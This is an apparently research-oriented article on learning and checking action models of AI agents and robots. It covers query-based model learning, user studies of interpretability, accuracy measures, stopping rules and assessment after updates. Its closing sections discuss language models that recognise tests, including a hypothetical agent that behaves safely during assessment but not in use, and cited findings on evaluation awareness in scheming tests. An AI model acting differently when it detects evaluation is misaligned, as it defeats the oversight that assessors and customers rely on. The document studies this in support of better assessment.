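| The player is next to the monster | The player is no longer next to the monster |

### What the theorems assume

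Verma and colleagues prove that the learned model accounts for every recorded change, and that the program can carry out each capability wherever its preconditions hold. They also prove that with unlimited random recordings the algorithm finds every capability with probability one, provided each one has some chance of appearing in the recordings. As with GLIB, an assessor can't use this result to decide when to stop.

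All these results require that the program can move between any two game states that have the same description. Link can do this by turning round, but the truck with no filling station could not.

The proof that the program can carry out every capability also assumes that the user's vocabulary can express the true preconditions. This is hard to satisfy even in a small game. To go next to the key, Link needs an open path to it, and the Zelda vocabulary has no predicate for a path. The vocabulary can express which squares are walls, but the squares that matter differ between maps, so no fixed list of preconditions works for every map. The preconditions learned on an open map could therefore be met even when walls surround the key and Link can't reach it.

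### Four games and two kinds of program

The experiments used four games from a research collection called GVGAI:

| Game | Task | Predicates in the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Zelda | Defeat Ganon, get the key, leave by the door | 7 |
| Cook-Me-Pasta | Collect ingredients, some perhaps behind a locked door, and combine them in the right order | 6 |
| Escape | Push blocks into holes to clear a path to the cheese | 6 |
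| Snowman | Carry three pieces to a goal square, one at a time, and stack them in order | 8 |

Verma and colleagues tested two kinds of program on each game. Search programs used the standard algorithm A\* to look for a route. Policy programs followed fixed rules, which the researchers wrote by hand, about what to do in each state. The method would also accept learned policies.

The number of questions rose with grid size in every game, for both kinds of program. This is disappointing, because a description with slots should be the same for a small grid and a large one. Verma and colleagues describe the increase as expected but don't explain it.

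Policy programs needed more questions than search programs in almost all cases, although each question took less time. Many questions failed because the waypoints were not on the route the policy would have taken. A "no" from such a program is therefore ambiguous. If its rules make it always fetch the key first, it may fail a question in which Ganon dies first, even though the game allows that order. This answer may be enough for a customer who wants to know what the program will do for her, but an assessor who wants to rule out dangerous behaviour should be more careful, because a small change to the rules could turn the "no" into a "yes".

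For Zelda, the user study used six learned capabilities: going next to Ganon, going next to the key, going next to the door, defeating Ganon, picking up the key, and opening the door. The experiments measured only the number of questions and the time for each. Verma and colleagues had compared AIA's learned models with a correct reference model, but they did not do this for the learned descriptions here and relied on the theorems for correctness.

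### Do the descriptions help people?

Verma and colleagues recruited 108 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and divided them at random into two groups of 54. Everyone read the rules of the Zelda-like game. After that, the groups saw different material:

| | Primitive action group | Capability group |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | Five keys | Six capabilities |
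| Choice of a short summary for each | From five phrases | From eight phrases |
| Main task | Choose the key presses that lead from one picture of the game to another | Choose the capabilities that do so |
| People in the analysis | 41 | 43 |

The main task had five questions with five possible answers each. A sixth question contained its own answer, and the researchers removed anyone who got it wrong. (They report discarding 23 responses, which would leave 85 people, not 84.)

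The capability group was faster on all five questions, and each difference was statistically significant. It also got more answers right, but Verma and colleagues report a significance test only for time. With groups of this size, accuracy on a single question has to differ by roughly 17 to 21 percentage points to reach the usual threshold for significance.

The capability group was also good at choosing summaries. All 43 people matched the right phrase to four of the six descriptions. For going next to the door, 91% were right and the rest chose "go next to wall". For picking up the key, 84% were right and the rest thought Link breaks it.

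These results are good evidence that people find it easier to reason about a game in terms of capabilities than keys, but weaker evidence that they understand preconditions and effects. Once someone chose a summary such as "Defeat Ganon", the survey used that phrase for the capability. The capability group could therefore have answered the main questions from these phrases and the rules of the game, without going back to the learned descriptions. Even choosing the summary didn't require much understanding, because the description of defeating Ganon includes the sentence "The monster is defeated."

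The length of the answers may also explain part of the difference in time. One option for the primitive action group was a string of 13 key presses, which a careful participant had to trace across the grid square by square. Describing capabilities spares people that work, but a list of six well-chosen names might have done the same.

The study also can't show that preconditions and effects are better than another kind of explanation, such as a video or a few worked examples. The researchers deliberately described the keys in the same form as the capabilities, so both groups read conditions and results. The model was also small. The cocktail benchmark Barman has 17 actions, and a household robot would probably have more.

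### Learning the preconditions by breaking them

A user can give her first instruction without reading a whole model. *JEDAI* (2021) describes a teaching system in which people with no background in AI give instructions to a simulated robot and get an explanation when they make a mistake. Karia, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) extended it into a platform called JEDAI.Ed, described in *Using Explainable AI and Hierarchical Planning for Outreach with Robots*.

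The user builds a plan on the screen by joining blocks such as "move to the counter", and the system checks the plan after every block. If she tells the robot to put the blue can on the counter when it isn't holding the can, the system points this out, so she learns about a precondition as soon as she violates it. Planning tools work out the explanation, and a language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo in the study) only puts it into words, which reduces the risk of a made-up explanation.

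Karia and colleagues tested both systems on 42 university students with no background in computer science, half on each system. After three practice tasks, the students had 12 minutes to get a robot to deliver several cans in a coffee shop without help. The shortest solution took 16 instructions. The students then rated the system they had used on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 is neutral.

| | JEDAI.Ed | JEDAI |
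|---|---|---|
| Improves understanding of the robot's limits and capabilities | 3.23 | 2.90 |
| Helpfulness of the explanations | 3.38 | 2.42 |
| Students who did not solve the test task | 4 | 3 |

One more JEDAI.Ed student ran into a software error. Students using JEDAI.Ed solved the task in 235 seconds, 20% faster than those using JEDAI.

Karia and colleagues compared each rating with the neutral value but not with the other system's rating. Based on their averages and standard deviations, the difference in understanding is about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. The difference in helpfulness is about 3 standard errors and is probably real.

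The gain in speed seems to have come from the practice tasks. JEDAI.Ed keeps a score for each action, which rises when the student uses the action correctly without a hint and falls when she gets it wrong. It generates problems that need the actions she finds difficult. Another 19 students used JEDAI.Ed with random practice problems, and their times were similar to those with the older system. An assessor could similarly have the user practise on the preconditions she keeps forgetting.

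About 90 students at two high schools also tried the platform, and most finished all the tasks without supervision. But neither the school visits nor the main study tested whether anyone could predict what the robot would do. The students only rated their own understanding, which people can badly misjudge.

### Rules that people could not check

The evidence from temporal logic is much less encouraging. A formula in signal temporal logic (STL) states that a condition must hold always, at some point, or until something else happens, often within a given period. Researchers often call such formulas interpretable because every symbol has a precise meaning. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) collected 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic is interpretable. None of them had tested the claim on people other than their own authors.

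They then ran their own test with 62 adults, most from the general public and some from research groups that work with formal logic. Each participant saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a set of rules for the blue team. For each situation, participants had to decide whether every plan that obeys the rules wins, some plan that obeys them loses, or no plan can obey them.

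Suppose the rules require blue to avoid the red players and to reach the flag at some point. These sensible-sounding rules don't require blue to bring the flag home, which it must do to win, so a plan can satisfy them and still lose. Someone who imagines a reasonable player will assume the trip home without noticing that it's missing from the rules.

On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing would have scored 33%. Half of the rule sets in the pool guaranteed a win, so always answering that a win was guaranteed would have scored about 50%.

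Participants were right more often than wrong when the rules guaranteed a win, but the reverse was true when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they had found it. This is a bad way to decide whether to approve a robot, because it misses the situations in which the robot fails.

Several things that might have helped did not help much:

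- The participants saw the rules as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees. They liked the text best, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.
- People who knew formal logic did somewhat better, with large differences between individuals. The 13 most familiar with it were very confident, and equally so when they were wrong.
- Simpler rules were not significantly easier, although there was a slight trend in that direction.

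*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, tested whether people do better when they have to work through examples. Its 55 participants each judged whether ten sets of rules were safe in a simpler game, where the blue player has to reach a target within 30 steps and avoid the red players. Some participants had to draw three winning routes before answering that the rules were safe, or one losing route before answering that they were not. In one version, a program told them whether their routes obeyed the rules. A control group only gave answers.

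Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the three groups did not differ significantly. With only two possible answers this time, guessing would have given 50%. The scoring may have hidden some of the benefit of feedback, because participants in the feedback group who failed three times in a row could give up and guess, and Hurley and colleagues counted these guesses as wrong. Still, if drawing examples had helped a lot, the group that drew them without feedback should have done clearly better than the control group.

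### How much of this applies to action models

An action model is easier to use than a temporal formula for answering questions about a particular plan. The user checks the first action's preconditions, updates the facts that action changes, and moves on to the next action. She doesn't have to keep track of time limits or nested conditions.

There is some evidence that people do better when they judge a single case. In experiments by Greenman and colleagues, whose data Siu and colleagues reanalysed, people judged whether one given sequence of events satisfied a formula in linear temporal logic. They were right more often than participants in the capture-the-flag study, though they too found violations harder to recognize. But they were researchers or students trained in logic, and they chose between only two answers. In another study that Siu and colleagues summarize, students on a course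 in the specification language Z correctly interpreted logical implications 79% of the time. The description of a capability is much like an implication, which is an if-then statement, so even trained readers may get about one in five wrong.

The advantage over temporal logic disappears when the user asks whether the robot could ever do something, such as get into the medicine cabinet. Even if no single description mentions this, the robot might be able to fetch the key, unlock the cabinet and open it. To be sure that it can't, she would have to consider every sequence of capabilities, just as the participants had to consider every plan. With 15 capabilities there are 15⁴ = 50,625 sequences of four steps, and more when the choice of objects is included.

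A planning program can search the learned model for a sequence that opens the cabinet and show her the result, so she doesn't have to do this in her head. Reading one three-step plan is much easier than ruling out 50,000. If an exhaustive search finds nothing, she knows that the model contains no such plan, but the robot may still have capabilities that the model doesn't include.

Translating a model into English may not be enough to help users understand it. Verma and colleagues chose STRIPS-like descriptions partly because they turn easily into sentences, but in the capture-the-flag study, the English text gave no better results than the formulas. Siu and colleagues also report that in experiments by Vinter and colleagues, computer scientists trained in the formal language Z fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification mentioned things from the real world. Hurley and colleagues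 left out an English version for this reason.

The load_truck action shows how this could happen. In the model, a package is no longer at the location after loading, because it is in the truck. In ordinary English, a package in a truck at the depot is still at the depot. A reader who takes "at" in its everyday sense would expect that the robot could load the package a second time, while a reader of the PDDL version might notice the word "not". An assessor can reduce this risk by wording the predicate as "is standing at" or by adding a sentence saying that a loaded package no longer counts as being at the location.

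The tendency to approve rules probably carries over too, although none of the capability studies tested it. In the Zelda study, people looked for a sequence that works. They didn't have to recognize that a plausible plan would fail halfway, the kind of judgment the temporal-logic participants got wrong most often.

### Testing the user as well as the robot

An assessor who has used AIA can build such a test from the questions and answers the program stored. She can show the user the learned description, a start state and a plan, then ask how many steps the robot will complete and what the result will be. Logistics took 68 questions, so it provides up to 68 test items with known answers, including some where the robot stopped partway. These items suit the test because AIA chose each question to separate two models that differ in a single blank, and a user who has misread one precondition has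 a similarly small error in her understanding of the robot.

At least half the items should be plans that fail. Otherwise someone who expects every plan to work will get a high score, as a person who always approved the rules would have in the capture-the-flag study.

To compare two kinds of explanation, a researcher could give one group the learned model and another a set of recorded examples, then ask both the same questions. An 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 65% to 80% correct requires about 135 people per group if each person answers one question, and fewer if each answers several. An online study like the one on Zelda could recruit that many. A much smaller test is enough for a single customer. If she expects the robot to load a package that isn't there, the assessor knows which sentence of the description to rewrite.

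## Checking the model and keeping it current

An assessor who tests whether the user understands a model must also test whether the model is right. Researchers score learned models in three main ways, and a model that looks excellent by one measure can look useless by another.

### Three measures

Verma and colleagues scored AIA by the share of correct palm tuples, comparing the learned model with the true one blank by blank. *Learning STRIPS Action Models with Classical Planning* (2019) uses precision and recall, which count only the conditions and effects that a model contains. Precision is the share of the learned model's conditions and effects that are also in the true model, and recall is the share of the true model's that the learned model includes. A model that puts "absent" everywhere therefore has zero recall. According to the paper, both scores can still be low for a learned model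 that is equivalent to the true one.

Agreement on unseen queries measures how well the model's predictions match what the system does. For single actions, *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* uses "semantic" versions of precision and recall. Suppose an assessor tries loading in 100 states. The robot can load in 40 of them, and the model allows loading in 30, including 27 of those 40. The precision is 27 out of 30, or 90%, and the recall is 27 out of 40, or about 68%. A customer needs high precision if she wants her plans to work, and high recall if she worries about the medicine cabinet, because low recall means the robot can do things the model rules out. Precision alone is not very informative. For example, *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) treats an action the program failed to learn as never possible, which gives it a precision of 100% and a recall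 of zero.

For random outcomes, Verma and colleagues measure the distance between the predicted and the true probabilities:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{\langle s,c,s' \rangle \in D} \left| P_{\text{true}}(s' \mid s,c) - P_{\text{model}}(s' \mid s,c) \right|$$

D is a set of test transitions, each with a state s, a capability c and the resulting state s′. When the café robot tries to pick up an item, the three possible outcomes have true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the model gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is off by 0.1 for the first two outcomes and exact for the third. The average error over many attempts is 0.09, because the first two outcomes occur 90% of the time.

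This average hides rare accidents. If the robot breaks one plate in a hundred and the model predicts that it never breaks any, the distance is only 0.01. The average can also hide a missing precondition, because an action that fails produces no transition. If D contains only actions that worked, a model that allows an action in states where it would fail can still have a distance of zero.

With a real system, the assessor doesn't know the true probabilities and has to use observed frequencies, so even a perfect model has a distance above zero. In 50 attempts, the observed frequency of an outcome with probability 0.7 typically differs from 0.7 by about 0.05 by chance.

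### One wrong blank in fifty

Suppose the delivery robot has five instructions (open the doors, close the doors, load, drive and unload) and five facts apply to each. That gives 50 blanks. The learned model has 49 of them right, so it is 98% correct by the first measure. The error is in a blank for driving, where the model treats the doors as irrelevant even though the truck can't move with its doors open.

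Loading and unloading both need open doors. The customer asks a planning program to use the model to find the shortest way to deliver a package, and it returns

$$\langle \text{open},\ \text{load},\ \text{drive},\ \text{unload} \rangle.$$

The model predicts that all four steps will work, but the robot stops after two. The same happens with every delivery, because the model doesn't require closed doors, so the planner leaves them open. If 90 of the customer's 100 tasks are deliveries and the other 10 only move an empty truck with closed doors, the model mispredicts 90 of the 100 plans.

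*TempAMLSI* (2021) notes that one missing precondition or effect often leaves a learned model unable to solve new planning problems, so it also counts how many the model can solve.

The second measure also has a weakness, because its result depends on where the queries come from. If the assessor takes her test plans from the robot's own delivery records, then in every plan the robot closes the doors before driving. The model predicts all of these correctly and scores 100%, but it scores 10% on the plans made with the model. She should therefore include plans made with the model, since the customer will use those.

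### Testing without an answer key

Researchers can count how many of a learned model's palm tuples are correct on the benchmarks, because these come with a correct PDDL model. A real robot has no such model to compare against, and Verma and colleagues add that its true behaviour may not fit the planning language at all.

An assessor using AIA can stop asking questions once every blank is filled, a simple stopping rule that FAMA lacks. But the number of filled blanks measures only how much the algorithm has decided, and some of those decisions may be wrong. In the example of the crate that needs a ramp or a forklift, AIA fills every blank and the model is still wrong.

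The assessor therefore needs held-out queries, which the learning algorithm has never used. AIA's stored answers can't test its model, because AIA kept only models that fit them. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* used half of its recorded demonstrations for learning and the other half for testing. In the test, the learned model had to label each demonstration as possible or impossible. The optimistic model generally did better at first, and the safe model overtook it as the data grew.

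A run of correct predictions puts a limit on the remaining error. Suppose the model is wrong on a share e of all queries of interest. The chance that n random queries reveal no error is

$$(1-e)^n.$$

For e = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. As with the broken plates, 300 correct predictions in a row therefore make the assessor 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If she finds errors, she needs more queries for the same claim:

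| Wrong predictions | Queries needed for an error rate below 5% | Queries needed for an error rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

She has to choose the number of queries and how many errors she will accept before she starts. If she restarts the count after each error without changing the model, she will eventually get 300 queries in a row without an error. With an error rate of exactly 1%, this takes about 1,900 queries on average. If she repairs the model after an error, she needs fresh queries, because she has fitted the model to the old ones.

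The limit applies to queries like those she drew. If each query has one step, a ten-step plan could still fail almost 10% of the time. The errors may also all occur in one rare situation. If one query in 200 involves the medicine cabinet and the model is wrong about all of them, the error rate is 0.5%, and 300 random queries would miss the problem 22% of the time. An assessor who cares about the cabinet should test it separately.

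The same calculation shows how weak some stopping rules are. PCML, the algorithm for language-model agents, can stop after 20 queries in a row that reveal nothing new. If those queries were random, the assessor could conclude only that less than about 14% of further queries would reveal something new. PCML looks for queries that are likely to be informative, so its rule is probably better than that, but there is no estimate of how much better.

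### Questions about a whole environment

Some of the most important questions, such as whether the robot could ever get into the medicine cabinet, depend on everything it can do rather than on a particular plan. No single recording can settle them. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines an environment-level query as a function that takes a whole environment and returns an answer. Its protocol, WorldTest, tests whether an AI agent has learned enough about an environment to answer such queries.

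The agent first explores without any reward and can reset the environment at any time. It knows what kind of test will follow, but not the details. The protocol then changes the environment and gives the agent a task that it can do well only if it has understood the original. Because the score depends only on what the agent does, the test works for a person, a neural network or a program with an action model.

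Warrier and colleagues built 43 small grid worlds, with three tasks for each:

- In masked-frame prediction, the agent watches a partly hidden sequence and chooses which of six options shows the missing part of the last picture.
- In change detection, one of the rules changes during the test, and the agent has to report the earliest moment at which this happens.
- In planning, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without being able to reset.

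The study tested 517 people and five AI models from 2025, including Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. People did better in all three kinds of task. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the "human" score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt. The models are also old by now, so the gap may have changed.

The exploration records are more useful to an assessor than the scores. People used about an eighth of their actions to reset and another eighth to wait and watch. No model used more than 7% for the two together, and Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 environments. After a reset, people often repeated much of what they had just done, as an experimenter would to check a result. Warrier and colleagues think this helped people test their ideas, but say proving it would take a further experiment. AIA resets by design, since every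 query starts from a chosen state. An assessor who lets a language model explore should probably tell it to reset and repeat its earlier actions.

She can also use the three tasks to test her learned model. It should predict facts she has hidden from it, find plans in a rearranged depot, and show her when the robot stops behaving as it used to, which she needs to know after an update.

### After an update

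Learning the whole model again after every update wastes most of the earlier work. DAAISy, a program that Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava present in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (2022), starts from the old model and asks only about the parts that may have changed.

One example is a rover that could collect a rock sample whenever its battery was at least half full. After an update, it needs a full battery. Mission planners who don't know this will send it to collect samples when its battery is too low.

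DAAISy needs the old model and a few recordings of the updated system. It looks for two kinds of change.

New abilities show up directly in the recordings. If driving requires a blue location in the old model, but a recording shows the robot leaving a red one, that requirement must be wrong. DAAISy checks each fact before and after each recorded action, works out which combinations of precondition and effect are still possible, and marks the blank as suspect if the old combination is not among them.

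Lost abilities are harder to find, because a recording of successful actions doesn't show what the robot can no longer do. A rover that collects a rock with a full battery fits both the old rule and the new one. DAAISy therefore asks the system for the shortest plan it can find for a task, and compares it with the shortest plan in the old model. With a half-full battery, the rover in the old model can collect the rock at once, but the updated rover recharges first. The old plan is shorter, so something in it must have stopped working. The two plans first differ where the old one collects the rock, so DAAISy marks every blank for that action as suspect.

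It then empties the suspect blanks, keeps the rest of the old model, and fills the gaps with queries, much as AIA does.

### How much this saves

Nayyar and colleagues tested DAAISy on six competition benchmarks. The benchmark itself played the updated system, and they made "old" models by changing blanks at random. DAAISy saw one recording of ten actions. This table shows the average number of queries when half of all blanks had changed:

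| Benchmark | Blanks | AIA | DAAISy | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 20 | 15.0 | 6.5 | 57% |
| Miconic | 36 | 32.0 | 7.7 | 76% |
| Satellite | 50 | 34.0 | 9.0 | 74% |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 40.0 | 11.4 | 72% |
| Termes | 134 | 115.0 | 27.0 | 77% |
| Rovers | 402 | 316.0 | 61.0 | 81% |

(The count for Gripper is 20 here and 30 in the earlier table, probably because this one leaves out facts that don't fit an action.)

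The number of queries rose with the amount of change and always stayed below AIA's. But the figures for AIA show how many queries it took to become as accurate as DAAISy, and DAAISy's models were often far from perfect:

| Share of blanks changed | Accuracy of the updated model |
|---|---|
| Up to 40% | Nearly perfect for Gripper and Blocksworld |
| More than 50% | At least 70% on five of the six benchmarks |
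| All | At least 50% on all six |

AIA reaches 100% if it is allowed to finish. When half of the blanks have changed, an assessor who does nothing already has a model that is 50% correct, so an accuracy of 70% is a modest improvement. At 70%, the Satellite model would still have 15 wrong blanks, and in the delivery example one wrong blank was enough to spoil 90% of the plans. Much of the saving at high levels of change therefore comes from leaving errors in place. DAAISy makes more sense after a small update. Nayyar and colleagues leave open how much has to change before it is better to start again.

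Real updates also differ from random changes. A developer who rewrites the gripper software may change ten blanks for one action and none for the others. If the recording doesn't include that action, DAAISy may miss all ten.

### Changes it can miss

DAAISy asks about a blank only if something in the recordings conflicts with the old model. It can therefore miss several kinds of change:

- The changed action doesn't appear in the recordings or in the old model's shorter plans.
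- The robot has lost one way of doing a task but has another that takes the same number of steps.
- The robot doesn't look for the shortest plan, so the comparison tells the assessor little. Many learned policies and language-model agents can't be told to plan optimally.
- The new behaviour depends on a fact outside the vocabulary, such as fuel.

The method also assumes fixed outcomes and complete observations. Nayyar and colleagues prove that the updated model fits all the recordings and answers, and that it is completely correct if the recordings contain a sign of every change. The assessor cannot know whether they do, but she can make it more likely by choosing tasks that use every instruction at least once.

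If she still has AIA's questions and answers from the first assessment, she can check more thoroughly by asking the updated robot all the old questions. AIA chooses each question based on the answers to earlier ones, so if every answer is the same, a new run with the same settings would produce the same model. For Logistics this takes 68 queries, as many as learning the model again, but she doesn't need a planning program to find them. For Freecell that saves about 20 minutes of computation. If an answer has changed, the plan in that question shows her which actions to examine. The check depends on the same assumptions as AIA, so it can miss a change in fuel use.

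### Systems that recognize a test

All these checks describe how the system behaves when the assessor queries it. It may behave differently in use, either because the simulator has faults or because the system detects that it is being tested. A simple robot controller cannot detect this, but a language-model agent might refuse to open the medicine cabinet during an assessment and then open it in the customer's kitchen. The checks would miss the difference, because every answer during the assessment, including those to 300 held-out queries, would fit the learned model.

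In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the exchange served a real task or was meant to measure performance.

The score, called AUROC, is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

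This experiment measures what models recognize when asked. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided that the model answers honestly, which they didn't test. Their real transcripts come from public sources and may not resemble a company's traffic. The result also depends on who wrote the transcripts, which explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings. All the models rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

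Models seem to distinguish tests from real use even without being prompted to. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models. In all of them, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Li and colleagues also cite Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Apollo observed that in up to a third of its test runs for scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about whether it was being evaluated.

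A system that recognises it is being tested harms the action model only if it then acts differently. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which altering models' internal signals for test awareness changed their safety-related behaviour. A system may behave better in a test because it detects that it is being watched, or worse because it treats the test as a simulation in which its actions have no consequences.

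Plan-outcome queries are probably easy to recognize, because they start from an arranged state, involve one to three steps, and serve no purpose a customer would have. The assessor can hide them among ordinary tasks, but each query then takes more steps, which makes AIA less efficient.

She can also start from a real conversation, using a technique Li and colleagues describe: remove the last reply and have the model under test write a new one. They found that the original writer's influence remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models, so the assessor should use her own agent's records if she can get them.

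### Comparing predictions with real use

The most direct check is to compare the model with logs from the customer's house. The assessor translates each logged state into the user's predicates, applies the model to the next action, and compares the prediction with what happened. If the model makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen steps, the 1% limit holds for real use like that in the logs.

Suppose instead that the model is right about 297 of 300 test queries but only 285 of 300 similar steps from the logs. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. To find the cause, the assessor can set up the 15 steps the model got wrong in the simulator and give the same instructions. If the robot's software sends the motors the same commands as it did in the house but the result differs, the simulator is wrong. If the commands differ, the system is behaving differently, perhaps because it recognizes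 the test, has been updated, or has something different in its memory.

Logs contain few failed actions, so the records of a robot that always closes its doors before driving can't be used to check what the model predicts about driving with them open. The logged steps are also not fully independent, so 300 trips along the same street are not much better evidence than one. If an agent misbehaves only in a rare situation, the logs may not include the misbehavior until it has already caused damage. The customer also has to agree to share records of what happens in her home.
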